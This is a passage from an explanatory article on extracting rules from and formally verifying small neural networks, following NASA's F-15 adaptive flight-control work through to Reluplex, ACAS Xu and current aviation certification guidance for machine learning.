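At ten seconds a rule, a reviewer would need 278 hours to read the 100,000 rules for five inputs, even though the sentence "the output is the average of the inputs" describes the function exactly. The number of rules is so large because of the form they take, and it would be the same for a network of one unit or a thousand.

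Real derivatives are easier to cover with boxes than this. Many barely change over large parts of the flight envelope, where one big box is enough, and an input that has no effect needs no cuts. The IFCS tolerance also looks wide. If it allows an error of 15 percent of the range in either direction, a reviewer might accept conclusions 30 percent wide, and the averaging function would then need only 38 boxes for three inputs and 412 for five. But conclusions that wide use up the whole tolerance, so they could not distinguish a good network from a barely acceptable one.

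### What the hardness results rule out

Even when a short set of rules exists, a program may have trouble finding it. *On the complexity of rule extraction from neural networks and network-querying* (Golea, 1996) showed that finding the smallest set of if-then rules equivalent to a trained feedforward network is NP-hard, so a fast method for finding that set would also solve the clause puzzles from the previous section quickly.

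An engineer can easily build a network that switches on exactly when all the clauses of a logic puzzle hold. If the puzzle has no solution, the network never switches on, and its smallest rule set is empty. A program that always found the smallest rule set would therefore reveal whether any given puzzle has a solution.

Some networks have no short equivalent set of ordinary rules. One example is a network that switches on when an odd number of its 20 inputs are true. It uses 20 hidden threshold units, where the first switches on if at least one input is true, the second if at least two are, and so on. The output unit alternately adds and subtracts their values, which gives 1 for an odd number and 0 for an even number. The network stores 441 numbers. An ordinary rule for this network must specify every input, because changing any one of them changes whether the number is odd or even. Each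 rule therefore covers a single combination of inputs, and the full set has 524,288 rules. Ten rules of the form "exactly 7 of the 20 inputs are true" would cover the same combinations, so a rule set's length again depends on what a rule may contain.

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet, Pérez and Subercaseaux (2020) studied how hard it is to explain one answer by finding the smallest set of input values that guarantees it, whatever the other inputs are. For a single unit this is easy, because a program can drop the inputs that matter least as long as the answer stays certain. If *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ are true and *x*₅ is false in Craven's example unit, three of these values are enough, as in the rule "*x*₁ and *x*₂ and not *x*₅" found earlier. For a ReLU network with several layers, the problem is harder than NP-complete problems, under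 a standard assumption of computer science. The problem is NP-complete even for a decision tree, so turning a network into a tree does not make every question about the network easy.

All these results concern the worst case, with no limit on the number of inputs. The clause network needs one input for each letter of the puzzle, as does the network in Wurm's proof about checking rules. The results do not rule out a fast method that finds a somewhat longer rule set, tolerates a few disagreements, or works on most networks that engineers train. They have little bearing on networks with three to five inputs, like those on the F-15. With so few inputs, the number of separate pieces grows only as a power of the number of hidden units, although the power can be large.

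### Converting a network into linear pieces

A program can list the linear pieces of a ReLU network exactly, because the network is a weighted sum of its inputs wherever the same units are active.

A network with two inputs and three hidden units shows the procedure:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(x-1) + 2\,\text{ReLU}(y-1) - \text{ReLU}(x+y-3)$$

The three units switch along the lines *x* = 1, *y* = 1 and *x* + *y* = 3. Three on-off units have eight possible patterns, but if *x* and *y* are both at most 1, their sum can't exceed 3, so only seven patterns occur:

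| *x* > 1? | *y* > 1? | *x* + *y* > 3? | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 0 |
| yes | no | no | *x* − 1 |
| yes | no | yes | 2 − *y* |
| no | yes | no | 2*y* − 2 |
| no | yes | yes | *y* − *x* + 1 |
| yes | yes | no | *x* + 2*y* − 3 |
| yes | yes | yes | *y* |

Read from left to right, the table is a decision tree with six tests and seven leaves. Its fidelity is 100 percent over all inputs, and unlike the exact rules for the DCS, it gives the output as well as the region. *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) showed that every network with piecewise-linear units has an exactly equivalent decision tree.

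A second layer splits the pieces again. Suppose a unit in that layer computes ReLU(*z* − 1). It switches where *z* = 1, and this boundary bends each time it enters a new piece. The boundary follows *x* = 2 while *y* is below 1, then *x* + 2*y* = 4 up to the point (1, 1.5), then *y* = 1.5 to the left of that point. It cuts three of the seven pieces in two, so the four units produce ten pieces out of 16 conceivable patterns.

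For one hidden layer, geometry limits the number of pieces to the sum of the binomial coefficients $\binom{h}{0} + \binom{h}{1} + \dots + \binom{h}{d}$, where *h* is the number of units and *d* the number of inputs:

| Hidden units | On-off patterns | Pieces with 3 inputs, at most | Pieces with 5 inputs, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.05 million | 1,351 | 21,700 |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 20,876 | 2.4 million |
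| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 166,751 | 79 million |

Hanin and Rolnick (2019) found in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* that ordinary networks don't have the exponentially larger number of pieces that adding layers allows. At the start of training, the average number of pieces is at most about the number of units raised to the power of the number of inputs, whatever the depth, and in their measurements it stayed close to that limit during training. With five inputs, doubling the number of units can therefore multiply the number of pieces by 32.

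The pre-trained network's tanh units have no straight pieces, so a program would first have to approximate them with straight pieces. Using the approximation described earlier, which bends in 13 places, a network with 20 hidden units could have up to 2.5 million pieces for three inputs and up to 5.9 billion for five. Many of them would lie outside the flight envelope. A computer could check each of the 2.5 million pieces against a requirement, but the list would be too long for a person to read.

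### Smaller trees that imitate the network

A short description of a network loses some fidelity, and how much depends on the shape of the tests. Suppose a network outputs "yes" when *x* + *y* is above 0, with both inputs between −1 and 1. A tree that tests one input at a time can only approximate the slanted boundary with steps. If it cuts *x* into 25 strips and tests *y* once in each, it agrees with the network on 99 percent of inputs and needs 49 tests. With four inputs in the sum, the same approach cuts three of them into 25 parts each, which gives 15,625 columns for about the same fidelity.

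ExLMT, the method of Dancey and colleagues, puts the slanted part into the leaves. Like TREPAN, it learns from the network's answers. It first fits a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability for each class, to all of the data. Then it splits the data with tests on one input each and refines the regression within each part. It would need no tests for the example above. On 12 benchmark problems, its trees had higher accuracy and fidelity than those of the standard tree-learning program C4.5 and of ExTree, an earlier extraction method. But each leaf is harder to read because it contains a weighted sum of several inputs.

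Controllers raise a further problem, because the answer at one moment affects the inputs at the next. A tree trained only on situations that the network reached may make a small error, drift into a situation that it has never seen, and do worse there. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) designed the VIPER algorithm, described in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, to deal with this:

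1. Run the network as the controller and record each situation with the action it chose.
2. Train a decision tree to choose the same actions.
3. Let the tree control the system, and record what the network would have done in each situation that the tree reached.
4. Add these records to the data and train a new tree, giving more weight to situations where a wrong action costs more.
5. After several rounds, keep the tree that performs best.

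The weight in step 4 is the difference between the network's estimates of how well the best and worst actions will turn out. If the best action in a situation is worth 100 points and the worst 99, the weight is 1. If the worst is worth 20, the weight is 80. The tree therefore uses its few tests on situations where the choice of action matters most, and it can often disagree with the network elsewhere without losing performance.

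The researchers tested VIPER on a version of the video game Pong, a simpler game based on it, and the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. In all three, the tree performed as well as the network. They also proved that the tree for the simpler game never loses and that the tree for the cart keeps the pole stable. Because the tree replaces the network, these proofs apply to the controller itself and don't depend on the tree's fidelity to the network, the problem that undermined proofs about the DCS box rules.

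These tasks have only a few possible actions, whereas an IFCS network returns numbers. A tree with a constant at each leaf divides the input space into boxes, so the minimum of 10<sup>*d*</sup> boxes for the averaging function also applies to it. Such a tree would also amount to a lookup table with an uneven grid, and McDonnell Douglas had adopted neural networks to replace large lookup tables.

For language models, researchers have accepted partial agreement. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic replaced part of a language model's internal calculation with units that people can often interpret. The resulting "replacement model" predicted the same most likely next word, or piece of a word, as the original in about half of the cases they tested. To study a particular prompt, they add correction terms that make the two models' outputs identical,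 but the corrected model is exact only for that prompt, and the correction terms have no readable meaning.

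## Why the NASA work stopped and what took over

A change of controller probably helped end the NASA work. While the institute in Fairmont was publishing its rules for the DCS, NASA was designing a second-generation controller without a DCS. The growth of rule sets did not end the work, because the IFCS networks were small enough to describe.

### The last publications

The institute's research led to two books. Taylor's came out in November 2005 and collected methods from the first stage of the work. Its publisher promised that a comprehensive guide would follow, aligned with the software verification standard of the IEEE, an engineers' association. Pullum, Taylor and Darrah published that guide, *Guidance for the verification and validation of neural networks*, in April 2007 as a supplement to the standard's 1998 edition. NASA's contract had called for a guide of this kind, so the book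 probably completed the contracted work. It also seems to be the last NASA-funded publication from the group that wrote the DCS rules.

In 2004 Darrah and colleagues expected NASA's Ames Research Center to fund a feasibility study with Prologic, a company in Fairmont, on developing rule extraction into a software tool to help with verification and validation. The money would come through a programme that moves research into small businesses. There is little sign that such a tool was built. When Elsarrar extracted rules from the same kind of network in 2019, he used a MATLAB program, as the institute had done 15 years earlier.

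Sensitivity analysis lasted longer at NASA because engineers could apply it to whichever network flew next. In October 2006, Stephen Jacklin of Ames told a committee of aerospace control engineers about NASA's methods for checking learning systems. In *Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools* (2006), he called them a "(partial) solution" that might help meet future certification requirements.

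### A controller without cells

SpaceNews described the DCS flights as a proof of technology for the project's "direct adaptive (Generation I)" concept, and NASA also called Generation II direct adaptive, but the two generations learned different things. The DCS stored corrections to aerodynamic derivatives, which a parameter identification program first had to estimate from the aircraft's motion. Generation II learned directly from the aircraft's failure to follow the pilot's commands, without those estimates.

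Burken, Williams-Hayes and colleagues (2006), in *Adaptive Control Using Neural Network Augmentation for a Modified F-15 Aircraft*, describe how it worked in pitch and roll:

1. A reference model converts the pilot's stick movement into the rotation rate that a well-behaved aircraft would have.
2. The controller compares this rate with the actual one and calculates a correction from the difference.
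3. A neural network adds a further correction, which it learns from the same difference.
4. The controller works out which surface movements would produce the required acceleration, using a simple model of the aircraft.

The model in step 4 started from constant derivatives for a single flight condition, and the paper describes no role for the pre-trained network. The second generation therefore appears to have dropped both networks that reviewers had been trying to interpret.

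Their replacement was a set of three sigma-pi networks with six inputs for roll, seven for pitch and ten for yaw. In the usual sigma-pi design, the inputs fall into groups and the network multiplies one input from each group, so groups of two, three and four inputs give 24 products, each with its own weight. The IFCS engineers left the products out to limit the number of weights. What remained was a weighted sum:

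$$U = \sum_i W_i B_i$$

Here *B<sub>i</sub>* is an input that an S-shaped function has mapped to the range from −1 to 1, *W<sub>i</sub>* is its weight, and *U* is the correction. Each input had one weight, and the three networks had 23 weights in total.

The box-rule algorithm can't run on a sigma-pi network, because it starts by recording the nearest centroid for each input and a sigma-pi network has no centroids. A program could still cover the input space with boxes, but the network computes a weighted sum, the kind of function for which boxes work worst. By the earlier calculation for an average, seven inputs would need ten million boxes to narrow the output to a tenth of its range, and those boxes would be harder to read than a formula and seven weights.

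The learning rule is also simple enough to analyze by hand:

$$\dot W_i = -G\,\big(e\,B_i + L\,|e|\,W_i\big)$$

The left side is the rate at which the weight changes, *e* is the error signal, *G* sets the speed of learning and *L* limits how far a weight can grow. Suppose *B<sub>i</sub>* is 1, *e* is 0.2, *G* is 2 and *L* is 0.5, and the weight starts at 0. The network updates its weights 80 times a second, so the first update changes the weight by −2 × 0.2 × 0.0125 = −0.005. As the weight approaches −2, the second term cancels the first and the change shrinks to zero. Because no input exceeds 1 in size, no weight can grow past 1/*L*, here 2, as long as the updates are small. The pitch network's output then stays between −14 and 14 however long it learns. Such a limit would be harder to derive for a DCS, because its centroids move and its number of cells grows.

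The engineers also put fixed limits on the network's weights. Burken, Hanson and colleagues explain in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws* that these restricted the network's authority in the first flights. They cite a mathematical proof that the tracking error and the weights stay bounded.

### What the bounds did not prevent

The proof did not guarantee that the aircraft would be pleasant to fly. In simulation, the networks helped with both failures the team tried. When the canards moved the wrong way, the aircraft overshot the commanded pitch rate two or three times without the networks and settled faster with them. When one stabilator was jammed four degrees from its normal position, the networks reduced the unwanted vertical acceleration during rolls by about 40 percent.

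The flights began in early 2006 and gave mixed results. The networks still helped with the canard failure. With a jammed stabilator, pilots flying in close formation rated the handling 4 on average without the networks and 5 with them, on a scale where 1 is best and 10 is worst. One pilot's rating went from 4 to 7. Burken, Hanson and colleagues caution that a definitive rating would need more data. The aircraft also tended towards pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's responses fall out of step and reinforce each other.

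They traced much of the trouble to one input. That input included the ordinary controller's output, and the error signal the network learned from came from the same controller. The two signals usually had the same sign, so the weight on the input kept growing in one direction, which had the same effect as raising the controller's gain. The network's squashing function has a slope of one half near zero, so a weight of 1 would raise the gain by about half. A delay of four to five frames, or 0.05 to 0.06 seconds, between the network and the flight computer meant that some error always remained, so the weight grew further.

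Rules extracted before the failure would have missed this, because the weight grew afterwards. Sensitivity analysis suits the problem better. In a weighted sum, the sensitivity to an input is its weight times the slope of the squeezing function, so an engineer who tracks the weight also tracks the rising gain. But the oscillation came from the loop that joined the network, aircraft, delay and pilot, so no analysis of the network alone would have predicted it. The next version, Generation 2a, no longer used the controller's output as an input and performed significantly better with failed control surfaces.

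### Weighing the explanations

No published document gives a reason for the end of the rule work, so any explanation has to rest on dates and circumstances.

The change of network is the explanation that best fits the dates. NASA held the critical design review for the second generation in September 2004, the same year Darrah and colleagues published their rules. The exact rules followed in 2005, but by then the next aircraft had no DCS for a reviewer to apply them to. NASA's switch of networks is documented, but its effect on the rule work is an inference. The institute kept publishing until 2007, though its contract covered neural networks in general and not only the F-15's.

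NASA was still interested in verification at that point. Burken, Williams-Hayes and colleagues list four objectives for the second generation, and one is to gain flight experience for developing verification and validation processes. The end of the IFCS can't explain the timing either, because the project was still improving its controller after the 2006 flights. The end of the institute's contract is more likely to have mattered, since the group had delivered its guide and would have needed new money to continue. By 2019 Darrah was supervising work on the rules as a mathematics professor at West Virginia University.

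It is well documented that exact rules are hard to read, but not that this was a reason the work stopped. The difficulty probably made a commercial tool harder to sell, but that would have been a reason to look for a compromise, such as the two-step refinement that Elsarrar mentions.

A lack of demand probably hurt the work more. The F-15 was an experimental aircraft, so its engineers did not have to persuade a certification authority that they understood the network. They could keep the risk low by staying within a subsonic envelope, using software to simulate failures by holding surfaces at set positions, and running a safety monitor on board. When a network has limited authority, a reviewer mainly needs to know that the limits work. The precautions are documented, but the conclusion that they made extracted rules unnecessary is an inference. Jacklin's 2006 slides refer to "future" certification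 requirements, which is consistent with that inference.

Many researchers neglected neural networks in the 2000s, but NASA was flying new ones in 2006, so a general loss of interest doesn't explain well why its work stopped. The later revival of the field through deep learning does help to explain why nobody returned to rule extraction. By then, networks often had millions of weights, and researchers who wanted guarantees had begun to seek them without writing rules first.

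### What remained in use

Work on the DCS and its rules continued in West Virginia. In his dissertation, Elsarrar describes uses of the network outside the F-15 project, including monitoring the condition of unmanned aircraft in flight. He writes little about checking requirements, which was the original purpose of the rules.

Sensitivity analysis became part of ordinary design. Burken, Hanson and colleagues mention it only in passing, as one reason for leaving products of inputs out of the sigma-pi networks. Products make the effect of one input depend on the values of the others, so leaving them out gives each input its own weight, which an engineer can check separately.

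Both ideas also returned in research on much larger networks. In *When to Trust AI*, Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe Anchors, a method that explains a single decision with a rule. It changes the input in many ways and looks for conditions under which the network keeps giving the same answer. Because the method relies on samples, its rule may fail on an untested input, as box rules may.

They also describe integrated gradients, which corrects a weakness of plain slopes. For example, the one-unit network *y* = tanh(*x*) has a slope of about 0.01 at *x* = 3, so the input seems to have almost no effect. Yet the output is 0.995, and it would be 0 if the input were 0. Integrated gradients averages the slope along the path from a baseline, here 0, to the actual input, then multiplies by the distance. The average slope is about 0.332 and the distance is 3, which gives 0.995, the full change in the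 output. The method explains the output for one input, but it doesn't limit how much the output can change for nearby inputs.

Kwiatkowska and Zhang recommend formal proofs for safety-critical uses, where the computation they require is justified. For less critical uses, they suggest methods that approximate a network's decisions. NASA had hoped to use an approximation, the box rules, in a safety-critical case.

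### Proving a requirement on the network itself

The methods that took over checking requirements analyze the network itself instead of extracted rules. The engineer states a requirement as one condition on the inputs and one on the outputs, and a program tries to prove that every input meeting the first condition produces an output meeting the second. The program finds a proof, finds a counterexample or reaches no conclusion. This removes the weakness of the earlier approach, in which a proof about the rules might not hold for the network.

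Kwiatkowska and Zhang use a small network of ReLU units that shows how such programs work. Its first output is

$$y = \text{ReLU}(z_1 + 3z_2), \qquad z_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad z_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

Suppose the requirement is that *y* must be at most 6.5 whenever both inputs lie between −1 and 1.

Interval arithmetic gives a range of −2 to 2 for both inner sums, so *z*₁ and *z*₂ lie between 0 and 2. Then *y* is at most 2 + 3 × 2 = 8. This bound is above 6.5, so it doesn't show whether *y* can exceed 6.5.

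**Straight-line limits.** For any sum *s* between −2 and 2, ReLU(*s*) is at most 0.5*s* + 1, the straight line that joins the two ends of the curve. Applying this limit to both units gives *y* ≤ 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 4, which is at most 7. This is tighter than the interval limit because it accounts for how both units depend on the same inputs, but it is still too high.

The program now splits the problem into two cases, with the first unit off or on. If it is off, *z*₁ is 0 and *y* is at most 1.5(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + 3, which never exceeds 6. If it is on, *z*₁ is exactly *x*₁ + *x*₂ and *y* is at most 2.5*x*₁ − 0.5*x*₂ + 3, which also never exceeds 6. Both cases meet the requirement, so the proof is complete.

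The true maximum is 6, at *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = −1. If the requirement had been an upper limit of 5.9, splitting could not have proved it, and the program could have returned that point as a counterexample.

Kwiatkowska and Zhang call a method sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it also always reaches an answer. Methods that use only intervals and straight lines are sound but incomplete. Splitting into cases can make a method complete, but the number of cases may double with every unit that has to be split. Thrun's validity interval analysis was an early sound but incomplete method.

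### The collision-avoidance networks

The best-known early flight case was ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It advises the aircraft to turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or reports that the aircraft is clear of conflict. Its original lookup tables took up more than 2 gigabytes. Researchers trained 45 neural networks, which together took up less than 3 megabytes, to replace them, for much the same reason that McDonnell Douglas had replaced the F-15's tables.

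Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its relative heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. Six hidden layers of 50 ReLU units each lead to five scores, one for each possible advisory, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. Each network has about 13,300 weights and constant terms. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of nine values for the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation and five possible previous advisories.

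Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, set out to prove ten properties of these networks. One of them concerns an aircraft that is close, straight ahead and approaching. It applies when:

- the distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet
- the other aircraft is within 0.06 radians (3.4 degrees) of straight ahead
- the relative heading is at least 3.10 radians (178 degrees), which is almost directly opposite
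- the aircraft's own speed is at least 980 feet per second, and the other's at least 960

In all such cases, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. At these speeds the aircraft are less than a second apart, so advising that there is no conflict would be plainly wrong.

The antecedent is a box, as in the rules that Darrah and colleagues extracted from the DCS. Here, however, a person chose the limits from what the system is supposed to do, regardless of where the training data lay. The box fills about one part in 40 million of the networks' full input space, so even the 3 million random tests in Zakrzewski's calculation would most likely miss it.

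Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear programming problems, to ReLU units. It looks for a violation in these steps:

1. It assumes the opposite of the requirement, here that some input in the box gives "clear of conflict" the lowest score.
2. It gives each ReLU unit two variables, one for the sum that enters the unit and one for the value that leaves it.
3. It searches for values that satisfy all the linear equations and limits, and for the moment lets the two variables of a unit disagree.
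4. It picks a unit whose variables disagree and repairs one of them, then repairs whatever that has upset.
5. If the same unit keeps needing repair, it splits the problem into one case where the unit is on and one where it is off.
6. If it finds values with no disagreement left, they are a counterexample. If every case proves impossible, the requirement holds.

The delay in step 5 makes the method practical. With 300 units there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ on-off patterns, so a program that split every unit at the start would never finish. Most units never need a split, because the limits of the box already determine whether they are on or off, or because a repair is enough.

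The property above applied to 42 of the networks, and Reluplex proved it for all of them in just under eight hours, or about 11 minutes each. Another property is that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks at an average of 2.7 hours each and ran out of time on the other four. It also found a fault in one network. When the vertical separation was large, that network was supposed either to report "clear of conflict" or to continue its earlier weak left turn, and Reluplex produced an input for which it did neither.

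Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so the time can grow exponentially with the number of units, as it can when checking extracted rules. Their program also uses rounded numbers, so its proofs depend on rounding errors staying small. A mistake in the requirement would matter more than either limitation. Proving the ten properties does not show whether the advice is good in situations they don't cover.

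Later verification programs became much faster. Researchers compare them in the annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. The 2025 round still used the ACAS Xu networks as a test, along with image classifiers with several million weights. The contest has also included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, since 2022. The difficulty of verification depends on how many units the inputs can switch on or off, so checking a huge network when only a few pixels can change can be easier than checking a small network over its whole input space.

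The F-15's pre-trained network would have suited these tools in some ways. Its sub-networks had three to five inputs, no more than the ACAS Xu networks have. Its tanh units have no separate on and off cases to check, but a program can enclose their curves between straight lines and split the input range instead. The requirements would have been a bigger obstacle, because a program could not have proved that an error was "appropriate for the derivative range" until an engineer replaced that phrase with numbers.

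### What aviation authorities ask for

Aviation authorities now treat explanation and stability separately. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper is non-binding guidance for systems that assist people or work with them as a team. It distinguishes the explanations that developers, authorities and accident investigators need from those a pilot needs during a flight. The first group resembles the reviewers for whom the institute wrote its rules, but the paper does not require rules or any other single form of explanation.

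Sensitivity analysis has a closer counterpart in the paper. EASA asks applicants to verify that a trained model is stable across all its operating conditions, meaning that small changes in its inputs do not cause large changes in its outputs. It also asks for checks under adverse conditions. Slopes at sampled points would not be enough to show stability, but a limit like Zakrzewski's would come much closer. EASA mentions formal methods as one possible way to provide this evidence.

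In November 2025 EASA turned this material into a rulemaking proposal, NPA 2025-07, and invited comments until February 2026. The proposal sets out general specifications for trustworthy AI, which are not binding until EASA adopts them. EASA planned a further proposal to apply them to individual fields of aviation.

SAE in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe are jointly writing the industry standard, numbered ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE. It is meant to cover how to develop and certify aeronautical products that contain machine learning, and would be used alongside the successor to DO-178B, the existing guidance for ordinary airborne software. At the end of 2025 it was still a draft, focused on models that finish learning before they enter service.

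The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance sets out plans and principles but does not specify what evidence an applicant should submit. It distinguishes "learned" systems, whose behaviour is fixed when they enter service, from "learning" systems, which continue to change, and proposes starting with learned systems. EASA's concept paper has a similar scope. Under either approach, the F-15's pre-trained network could enter the process, while the DCS and the sigma-pi networks that replaced it would have to wait.
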